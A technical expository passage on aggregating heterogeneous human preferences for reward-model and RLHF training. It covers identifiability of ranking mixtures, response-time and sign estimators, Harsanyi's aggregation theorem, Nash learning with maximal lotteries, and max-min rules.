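|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters | a, b, c, d | a, b, d, c |
| Other half | b, a, d, c | b, a, c, d |

In both populations, a and b each get half the choices from any menu that contains both. If only one of them is available, everyone chooses it, and if neither is, c and d each get half. The two populations therefore have identical choice probabilities, although they share no ranking.

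The populations differ in which preferences the same rater holds. Suppose a is a brief accurate answer, b a detailed accurate one, c a brief inaccurate one, and d a detailed inaccurate one. In the first population, half the raters like brevity and half like detail. In the second, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers d to c, and everyone who prefers b to a also prefers c to d.

Turansick proves that this kind of swap is the only source of ambiguity. The shares are not unique if and only if the population contains two rankings that have the same top k options, for some k, but order those options differently and also order the remaining options differently. Swapping the lower parts of these two rankings for equal shares of raters then changes no choice probability. This can't happen with three options, because one of the two parts contains only one option and can't be reordered.

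With four or more options, if every ranking occurs among the raters, more than one set of ranking shares always fits their choices. Luce's formula with Gumbel noise gives every ranking a positive share, so even choices that fit the formula exactly on every menu could come from more than one population. Turansick shows that the list of rankings that occur is unique only when the shares are, so an analyst cannot recover that list either.

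Some sharply divided populations are identifiable. *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025) gives the example of the "Latin square" from social choice theory, in which the groups' rankings are rotations of one another, such as a, b, c, d and b, c, d, a. No two of them share a top option, a top two or a top three. But the paper also proves that, as options are added, the fraction of possible rankings that a model can allow while still uniquely determining the share of the population with each ranking quickly approaches zero.

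Restricting the possible tastes can make even pairs sufficient. Turansick describes a 2017 model by Apesteguia and colleagues with a restriction of this kind. Suppose the raters stand in a line, ordered by their taste for length, and whenever one rater prefers the longer of two responses, so does everyone further along. If 30 per cent prefer short to medium, 50 per cent prefer short to long, and 60 per cent prefer medium to long, the rankings follow directly:

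| Position in the line | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First 30% | short, medium, long |
| Next 20% | medium, short, long |
| Next 10% | medium, long, short |
| Last 40% | long, medium, short |

The result is reliable only if the assumption holds. If every pair split 50/50, this method would report two opposed camps even if all the raters had guessed.

Another exception applies when the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits it to Gul and Pesendorfer. To use it, a developer would have to ask raters to choose between lotteries over responses.

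### The order of average utilities

A developer may only want to know which response has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons of every pair are not always enough to determine this. Their proof uses only two responses, a and b. Every rater values a at 0 and makes no mistakes.

| | Half the raters value b at | The other half value b at | Average |
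|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| Second population | 1 | -3 | -1 |

In both populations, b wins half its comparisons. Any method that uses only the comparisons therefore ranks the options the same way in both, but b is better than a on average in the first population and worse in the second.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation cannot always find the language model with the highest average reward. If it always did, one could work out the average reward from the model's probabilities, which the theorem rules out.

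Recording who gave each label would not help in this example, because error-free answers contain no information about how strongly a rater prefers one option to another. A developer who wants average utility needs either to measure the strength of preferences or to make an assumption about it.

### Several labels from each rater

Rater identities show which preferences are held by the same person. In Fishburn's example, having each rater compare a with b and c with d is enough to distinguish the two populations. Raters who choose a over b also choose c over d in the first population, but choose d over c in the second. Having each rater rank only three of the four responses would not be enough, because both populations give the same rankings of any three in the same proportions.

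Chidambaram and colleagues use several labels per rater to fit a mixture model, which assumes that the raters belong to a fixed number of types. Their method, EM-DPO, trains a separate language model for each type by direct preference optimisation. Like Dawid and Skene's method for error rates, it uses *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps:

1. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, using the rater's labels and the current models.
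2. Re-estimate the size of each type, and retrain its model on all the labels, weighting each rater's labels by the probability that the rater belongs to that type.

The probability in the first step is

γᵢₖ = ηₖ Lᵢₖ / Σ ηₗ Lᵢₗ, summed over all types l,

where ηₖ is the estimated share of type k, and Lᵢₖ is the probability that a person of type k would give all of rater i's labels. Suppose there are two equally common types, one choosing the longer response 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After one label for the longer response, the rater belongs to the first type with probability 0.80. After three such labels, the probability is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985.

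The method assumes that raters of the same type have the same utility function, and that the prompts a rater sees do not depend on the rater's type. The developer must also choose the number of types.

A more flexible model gives every rater their own weights:

rᵢ(x,y) = θᵢ · φ(x,y).

Here φ(x,y) is a list of features of the response, which is the same for every rater, and θᵢ lists the weights that rater i puts on those features. The developer can name the features in advance, such as accuracy and length, or train a network to find them. If the network finds them, the individual weights have no fixed meaning, because doubling a feature and halving every rater's weight on it leaves all scores unchanged. Once φ is fixed, the developer can add a new rater by estimating only that person's weights.

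In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) fitted such weights to data from an existing experiment on patience. Participants chose between a smaller sum today and a payment of 10 after a delay of between one day and a year. The researchers used about 140 choices from each of 98 people to estimate that person's weights for the extra money and the delay. They compared the average of these weights with the weights from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices. The two sets of weights differed slightly in direction, by between six and seven degrees, and adding more pooled choices did not eliminate this difference.

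Averaging individual weights gives average utility only if everyone's choices are equally noisy, since a rater who makes fewer mistakes also gets larger weights.

### A favourite out of three

If utility is a weighted sum of known features, asking raters for their favourite among three responses can make it possible to recover their separate utilities without knowing who gave each label. Suppose length is the only feature, and a short, a medium and a long response have length values of -1, 0 and 1. Half the raters put a weight of β on length, and the other half put a weight of -β on it.

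| Weights | Short chosen | Medium chosen | Long chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone guesses) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 and -1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 and -2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

All three populations split 50/50 on every pair, but when raters choose among all three responses, they pick the medium one less often as the camps' tastes get stronger. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. If infinitely many raters each pick one favourite from three responses, and the responses' features vary enough, only one distribution of weights fits the choices.

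Fishburn's example allows any ranking, so it does not contradict the theorem, which assumes the feature model. Under that model, a rater's taste for brevity affects both the choice between a and b and the choice between c and d, so the analyst already knows a good deal about which preferences go together.

Chidambaram and colleagues also write that pairwise comparisons are insufficient for any finite number of labels per rater, but their proof covers only one label each. With two labels per rater, the camps in the table can be distinguished from raters who guess at random, because someone who has picked the longer response once is likely to pick the longer one again.

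Developers who collect favourites also have to fit a model with varying weights. Xu and colleagues showed that fitting Luce's formula with a single score per response can rank a less popular kind of response first.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times can supply the missing measure of strength. Echenique and colleagues use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In it, a running total of evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting at rate v, the rater's utility for b minus their utility for a. The rater chooses b when the total reaches a boundary B, and a when it reaches -B. If we ignore the time taken, the probability of choosing b is s(2Bv), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

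Response times make it easier to tell apart the two populations from the impossibility proof. With B = 2, the raters now make occasional mistakes, and b gets 51 per cent of the choices in the first population and 49 per cent in the second, so the populations are still hard to distinguish by choices alone. Raters with a utility difference of 3 in either direction take 0.67 units of time on average, while those with a difference of 1 take 1.93. The quick choices therefore mostly favour b in the first population and a in the second.

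To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues count each choice as z = 1 for b or z = -1 for a, multiply it by a weight w(t) that depends on the response time t, and take the average:

(1/n) Σ zᵢ w(tᵢ).

For a rater with utility difference v, the average of z is tanh(Bv), which is the probability of choosing b minus the probability of choosing a. In the drift-diffusion model, this rater's choice and response time are independent, so the average of z × w(t) is tanh(Bv) times the average of w(t). Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth function w for which the average of w(t) is v / tanh(Bv) for every v. With this w, the average of z × w(t) is exactly v, and averaging over raters gives the average utility difference for any mixture of tastes. For quick decisions, w(t) is close to B/t - 1/B. With B = 2, a choice of b counts as about 3.5 after 0.5 units of time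 and about 0.5 after 2 units.

The boundary B is unknown, but the fastest responses reveal it, because drift has little effect over very short times. Let L(λ) be the average of exp(-λt) over all responses, which for large λ depends almost entirely on the fastest ones. The estimate is

B ≈ [ log L(λ) - log L(4λ) ] / √(2λ).

With enough labels, this method finds the response with the highest average utility, even if each anonymous rater labels only one pair. Its distortion is therefore 1, which no method that uses only choices can guarantee. When there are many responses, the result requires utilities to be weighted sums of known features.

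In the data on patience, the response-time method came within about four degrees of the average individual weights with 5,000 choices, while pooled Bradley-Terry was more than six degrees away. Both angles are small, and the experiment involved two simple attributes instead of long texts. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models do not include response times.

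The main weakness is the assumption that all raters share the same boundary. A more cautious rater with B = 4 and a utility difference of 3 takes 1.33 units of time, twice as long as an otherwise identical rater with B = 2, and so appears to have a weaker preference. Long or difficult texts also take more time to judge, however strong the preference.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. It ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give larger score differences to faster choices. In simulations where raters differed in speed, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. It measures preference strength better, but it still learns one utility function for everyone, so it does not separate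 raters who want different things.

### Assuming that tastes are symmetric

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) needs only anonymous comparisons, but it makes a stronger assumption about the population, that raters' personal deviations from the average utilities are symmetric. This means that reversing the sign of every deviation leaves the distribution of deviations unchanged.

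Under this assumption, a majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Let t be the average utility of a minus that of b, and let D be the difference between a rater's deviations for the two responses. Then

p(a,b) = the average of s(t + D) over all raters.

If t is zero, this average is one half, because D and -D are equally likely and s(D) + s(-D) = 1. The average increases with t, so p(a,b) is above one half exactly when a has the higher average utility.

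The *sign estimator* therefore searches for scores that put as many labelled pairs as possible in the order the rater chose. Unlike the logistic loss, it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, however far apart the scores are. It recovers the order of the average utilities but not the distances between them.

Ordinary training can get this order wrong even when deviations are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show that if differences in features follow a normal distribution, pooled Bradley-Terry training learns a weighted average of the raters' feature weights. Each rater's influence on that average is proportional to their average p(1 - p) across pairs, where p is their probability of choosing the first response. For a single pair, p(1 - p) is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 for one who chooses the same response 99 per cent of the time, so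 raters with strong preferences have much less influence.

The populations in the impossibility proof have symmetric deviations of 2 and -2. Without mistakes, each pair is exactly tied, so the sign estimator can't help. If raters make mistakes as in the drift-diffusion example, b gets 51 per cent of the choices in the first population. The majority is right, but confirming it at two standard errors would take about 12,000 labels on this pair.

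Symmetry holds if the raters' weights follow a normal distribution, as economists often assume in mixed logit models. It fails in the college example, where the deviations from the average gain are -2.2 for the 80 per cent who would rather not read about the grant and 8.8 for the rest. The sign estimator matches the majority's preference and ranks the answer without the grant higher.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on preferences from *digital twins*, simulated people calibrated to real users, without making the tastes symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 degrees with ordinary training to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's preferences fell from 12 to 8 per cent. An error of 41 degrees is large, and simulated people may differ from human raters in ways that matter here. Aouad and colleagues also report that the method compares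 favourably with methods that track individual users.

### Labels, privacy and small groups

Estimating one person's utilities takes many labels. A rater who chooses one kind of response with probability 0.88 has a 28 per cent chance of choosing it every time in ten comparisons. If that happens, the best-fitting score difference is infinite. For this reason or a similar one, Echenique and colleagues left out two participants who had always made the same kind of choice. Modellers usually avoid infinite estimates by pulling each person's weights towards the average, which also hides some real differences.

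With a budget of 10,000 labels, a developer could collect 100 labels from each of 100 people or two labels from each of 5,000. The first plan measures a few people's preferences fairly accurately. The second covers the population much better and can show which preferences tend to go together, but provides little information about any one person.

Anonymous methods can need even more data. Aouad and colleagues note that the best general methods for estimating average weights have an error that shrinks as n^(-1/d), where n is the number of labels and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many labels. Under symmetry, the sign estimator's error shrinks as n^(-1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels.

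*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about the raters can improve training substantially, and that feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the single language model with the highest average reward.

Such records raise privacy concerns. A developer can replace names with codes, since fitting the models only requires knowing which labels came from the same person. But someone's weights on religious or political content are sensitive in themselves, and a long series of choices might reveal who made them. With Kaufmann and colleagues' method, the developer can delete the codes once the comparisons are in groups, and the response-time and sign estimators need no codes.

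Small groups remain difficult for every method. A group that makes up 2 per cent of raters can change a pooled choice probability by at most 2 percentage points. Near an even split, detecting a change of that size at two standard errors takes about 2,500 labels on the same menu. Even if each label is linked to its rater, a pool of 500 people would contain only about ten members of the group. More labels from those ten would give a more accurate estimate of their tastes, but researchers would have to recruit more members to learn whether the rest of the group shares those tastes.

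## If raters' values differ, what should one model be trained on?

A developer who knew every rater's utilities would still have to train one model for people who want different things. How to do that depends on what the learned score should mean.

### Three meanings of a score

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response a to response b, so training gives a the higher score. If the responses differ only in whether they state the correct dose of a drug, the score is an estimate of a fact. If all the raters want clear prose but sometimes misjudge it, the score describes a shared taste. But if 60 per cent want a blunt answer and 40 per cent want a gentle one, the score comes from a rule for combining conflicting interests, and the rule has favoured the majority.

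A developer needs a moral defence of any rule for combining people's interests, because more data can't show that the rule is right. People may agree completely about who prefers what and still disagree about how much weight a large group should get relative to a small one. A developer can check an estimate of a fact against a reference book and a description of a shared taste against new labels, so neither needs a moral defence.

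*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains how the purpose of labels affects how developers should collect and combine them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) If the labels are meant to establish facts, Condorcet's argument supports a majority vote. If they are meant to measure a population's preferences, developers should keep the percentages, since the disagreement is part of the measurement. If raters decide on the public's behalf, they form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their authority comes partly from being a random or representative sample, and whether the majority should then prevail is a question of fairness.

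Coyne adds that raters might only be applying the designers' judgments to new cases. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Such screening suits that purpose, but it would be wrong for consulting the public because it removes people who disagree.

Raters also need to know whether to report what other people think ("Would most people find this offensive?") or make a decision themselves ("Should the system be able to produce this?"). Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why raters often agree so little, and recommends a separate procedure for each aspect of a response.

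*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) proposes reading p(a,b) as one decision-maker's uncertainty about which response they would prefer. This suits a developer who is solely responsible for the result. But if 60 raters firmly want a and 40 firmly want b, the decision-maker must still decide how much weight to give each side.

### Why the score does not measure welfare

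The unit of a Bradley-Terry score is the noise in people's choices, so a developer can't defend the score as a measure of how much good a response does. A gap of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that a rater will choose the higher-scoring response, whether the choice matters a lot or a little.

Suppose one rater mildly dislikes American spelling, notices it at once, and chooses the British version 99 per cent of the time. Another rater's health depends on correct medical advice, but this rater finds the two answers hard to tell apart and chooses the safer one only 73 per cent of the time. Fitting each rater's choices separately gives score gaps of 4.6 for the spelling and 1 for the medical advice, so the more decisive rater appears to have more at stake.

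As we saw with distortion, win rates track average utility if raters are equally reliable and choice probabilities depend almost linearly on utility differences. Halpern and colleagues note that, without exact linearity, win rates alone can't reliably identify the response with the higher average utility. Equal reliability is also a strong assumption, because it requires people with equally strong preferences to choose equally consistently.

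### Comparing utilities between people

Economists faced this problem in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins argued that we can observe which of two things a person prefers, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. In his view, adding up different people's satisfactions requires a value judgment.

If we multiply all of one person's utilities by 2, that person's choices stay the same, even between lotteries. Suppose one person gains 2 units from a instead of b, and another loses 3. The total is then higher for b by 1. If we double the first person's utilities, the total is higher for a by 1, although neither person would choose differently.

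John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is the standard argument for adding utilities anyway. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the version that AI researchers use. It assumes that every person maximises expected utility, that the AI system does too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about how likely outcomes are. It also assumes that if everyone prefers x to y, so does the system. The system's utility must then be

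U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + ... + wₙUₙ(x),

with weights that do not depend on x.

To see why, suppose that everyone is indifferent between two lotteries but the system prefers the first. If some outcome is better for everyone than another, we can make the first lottery very slightly worse for everyone and the second very slightly better. If the changes are small enough, the system will still prefer the first lottery, even though everyone now prefers the second. The system must therefore be indifferent whenever everyone is, so its utility depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages both this list and the system's utility. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves averages in this way.

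Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. Doubling U₁ and halving w₁ leaves U unchanged, so the weights mean nothing until the utilities are on a common scale. A system that gives one person all the weight also satisfies the assumptions. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of becoming each member of society. But that person would have to compare one life with another, a comparison Robbins thought no observation could settle. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 avoids the question, but it treats a person with little at stake the same as one with a great deal at stake.

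The assumption of shared beliefs matters too. Suppose two football fans each bet £10 on their own team and each pay a £1 fee. If each is sure of winning, both want the bet. But together they lose £2 whoever wins, so a system that weights their money equally would have to reject the bet, whatever single probability it assigned to the result.

Ordinary reward-model training ranks responses by their average win rates, not by Harsanyi's sum of utilities, so his theorem can't justify that ranking.

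### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to maximising preferences even for a single person. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, may be unable to compare two options, and may come to prefer something because of an oppressive or addictive environment. Giving each option a single number leaves out the reasons behind a preference, and maximising a person's current preferences could lead a system to manipulate their later ones.

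They also point out that labels may not measure what the developer cares about. Suppose a developer asks people whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers do not settle whether such a model is fair to the copyright holders. Similarly, if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a majority vote on harmfulness will not detect it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diverse values treat preferences, and the values that shape them, as homogeneous and static.

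Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose training AI systems to meet standards appropriate to their role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which might give copyright holders a veto or give more weight to raters whom a harmful response would affect most.

One reply is that the developer would still need a way to handle disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that labels can provide information about a standard, and think much existing training already uses them this way, because raters judge which response is more helpful or harmless. But raters disagree about harmlessness too. A veto is itself a rule for combining conflicting judgments, and a negotiation needs rules about who takes part and what happens if they can't agree. Using preferences also respects what people want for themselves, which a standard set by others may override.

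The objection therefore gives developers good reason to choose their questions carefully and not to equate a high score with human welfare, but they still have to choose a rule.

### One score and an explicit rule

The simplest option is to keep the usual reward model and say openly how it combines people's labels. If the developer knows each rater's group, training can minimise

L = Σ ωg Lg, summed over all groups g,

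where Lg is the average logistic loss on group g's labels and the weights ωg add up to 1. With equal coverage of all pairs and a free score for each response, the result is a weighted version of the Borda order.

Publishing the weights lets others challenge them. In the earlier two-group example, one group ranks the responses a, b, c and the other ranks them b, c, a. If the first group has weight ω, the Borda scores are ω for a and 1 - ω/2 for b, so a ranks first only if ω is above two-thirds. A developer would rank b first whether they weighted the groups equally or by their sizes of 60 and 40 per cent.

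The main weakness of this option is that everyone gets the same ranking, even when majority preferences form a cycle and so give no good reason to put any response first. The weights also cannot recover how strongly people feel if the labels don't record it.

### A policy that no other beats on average

A *general preference model* avoids a single score and predicts p(a,b) from both responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe an efficient way to do this. In its simplest form, each response x gets two numbers, g(x) and h(x), and the log-odds of choosing a over b are

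g(a)h(b) - h(a)g(b).

If h is 1 for every response, this reduces to g(a) - g(b), the Bradley-Terry model. The two numbers can also represent a cycle. With (0.89, 0) for a, (-0.45, 0.77) for b and (-0.45, -0.77) for c, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a are all about 0.69, so each probability is about 2/3. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

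The network processes each response only once, so 100 responses to a prompt take 100 calculations, compared with 4,950 for a network that reads every pair. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on a test set of cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry does no better than guessing. Their model also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models.

Once there is no score to maximise, the developer needs another objective. Call the probabilities with which a language model produces its responses its *policy*, and let P(π, π′) be the probability that a random rater prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

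maximise, over π, the minimum over π′ of P(π, π′).

The best policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any other. In practice, the language model trains against responses from its earlier versions. For a fixed set of responses, and with no penalty for drift from the original model, the solution is a *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues for using it to train language models.

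The circular example from the opening section, with groups of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, illustrates the method. A majority margin is the winning side's share minus the losing side's. The margins here are 0.30 for a over b, 0.50 for b over c and 0.20 for c over a. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Probability in the maximal lottery |
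|---|---|---|
| a | 0.525 | 50% |
| b | 0.550 | 20% |
| c | 0.425 | 30% |

This mixture wins exactly half the time against any of the three responses, counting a draw with an identical response as half a win. The Borda rule would rank b first, but b gets the smallest share of the mixture because it loses clearly to a.

If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the two-group example with shares of 60 and 40 per cent, it chooses a, the majority's favourite, while the Borda rule ranks b first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences, with five people and three colours, to argue against standard reward-model training.

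The method's main weakness is that if 51 per cent of people rank the same response first, that response gets all the probability in the lottery, and the first choices of the other 49 per cent get none. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the unpenalised method mixes responses if and only if no response beats each of the others by majority. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but a minority gains only when the majorities form a suitable cycle, and neither its size nor the strength of its preferences guarantees it a share. When the method does mix responses, people who ask the same question may get different answers at random, which is more acceptable for a poem than for medical advice.

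Nash learning's low distortion is only a worst-case guarantee. Halpern and colleagues also note that adding a near-duplicate response can change the maximal lottery, even though adding an exact copy cannot.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who worries about minorities could instead maximise the average utility of whichever group does worst:

maximise, over π, the minimum over groups g of the average utility of π for g.

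Under this *max-min* rule, making a better-off group happier doesn't count in a response's favor. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but max-min selects the first.

The rule requires comparing how well off people are, not just how much they gain. In the rescaled college example, hearing about the Pell Grant is worth 1 to the students who need it, and not hearing about it is worth 0.1 to everyone else. If the model mentions the grant with probability q, the first group gets q and the second gets 0.1 × (1 - q). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q of about 0.09. The rule, which is meant to protect the worst-off, would then have the model mention the grant in only one answer out of eleven.

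That happens because both groups start from zero. If we add 5 to both utilities of the richer users, to reflect their better circumstances, the model trained with max-min always mentions the grant. The richer users would make the same choices with or without the added 5, so the developer can't learn which version to use from comparisons of the two answers.

Instead of measuring utility, a developer can protect the group with the highest training loss. Coyne discusses a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to groups with worse cumulative loss. But a high loss may only mean that the group's labels are noisy. If its members guess at random, their average loss cannot fall below 0.69, so giving their labels extra weight does not help any group.

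Max-min also requires labels that reveal the groups' preferences. With one anonymous comparison per rater, a developer can't distinguish two opposed groups from raters who don't care, and so can't tell which response max-min should choose. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough under mild conditions. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, because a broad group may hide a small one that does much worse.

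### Different answers for different people

The developer can avoid some conflicts by conditioning the model on the user or group. Each group g then has its own reward function r_g(x,y), and training maximises its average value when a member of that group asks. In the college example, the model would mention the grant only to students who need it.

The table compares this with the other objectives, assuming that raters make no mistakes, utilities are comparable as stated, and training can move the model as far as necessary.

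| Objective | Who hears about the grant | Utility of those who need it | Utility of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score from pooled labels | Nobody | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Nash learning | Nobody | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Max-min | 9% of users, at random | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Highest average utility for one shared answer | Everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A separate answer for each group | Those who need it | 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

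Conditioning the model on each user's preferences works best when one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. It can't resolve a conflict over a response that helps one user harass another. The developer still needs a shared rule for such cases, and the user's own preferences shouldn't decide them.

The model also needs information about each user. Developers could ask users about their family income, which some would rather not reveal, or have the model infer it from their writing, which would sometimes give the wrong answer. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each person may narrow the information they see and reinforce their existing views. Alternatives include showing several answers side by side or writing a consensus statement.

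*Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead predicts how each rater would judge a case and lets the developer choose the make-up of a simulated jury. Coyne considers this an exercise of authority because the developer must decide whose judgments count and in what proportion.

### The case for one score

A single score is useful even when it doesn't describe raters' preferences exactly. It ranks responses consistently, and a developer can publish the rule behind it. It also combines information efficiently, which Formenti and colleagues use to argue that general preference models may need more labels and may be easier for a language model to exploit.

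Their example has K responses and n labels for every pair, and assumes that a true score r exists, with

p(a,b) = 1/2 + r(a) - r(b).

A general estimator uses the observed share for each pair separately. A score-based estimator averages each response's results against all the others and predicts every pair from these averages. With probability at least 1 - δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

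- √( log(K(K - 1)/δ) / (2n) ) for the general estimator
- √( 2(K - 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) for the score-based estimator.

With 100 responses, 50 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, these limits are 0.35 and 0.06. Their ratio grows roughly with the square root of K. Large errors matter because training a language model against a preference model rewards it for producing responses that the preference model scores too highly.

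The argument compares upper limits on the errors, not the actual errors, and its general estimator treats each pair separately. A neural network like Zhang and colleagues' shares information between pairs, so the difference could be much smaller in practice. Formenti and colleagues also assume that one score explains all the preferences, which is the case most favourable to a score.

When the assumption of a single latent utility is false, extra labels eventually stop improving the score-based model. For the three equal groups whose majority preferences form a cycle, the best single score predicts 1/2 for every pair, while the true probability is 2/3. This error of 0.17 remains however many labels the developer collects. Estimating each pair's probability separately gives a typical sampling error of about 0.17 with 8 labels per pair and 0.05 with 100.
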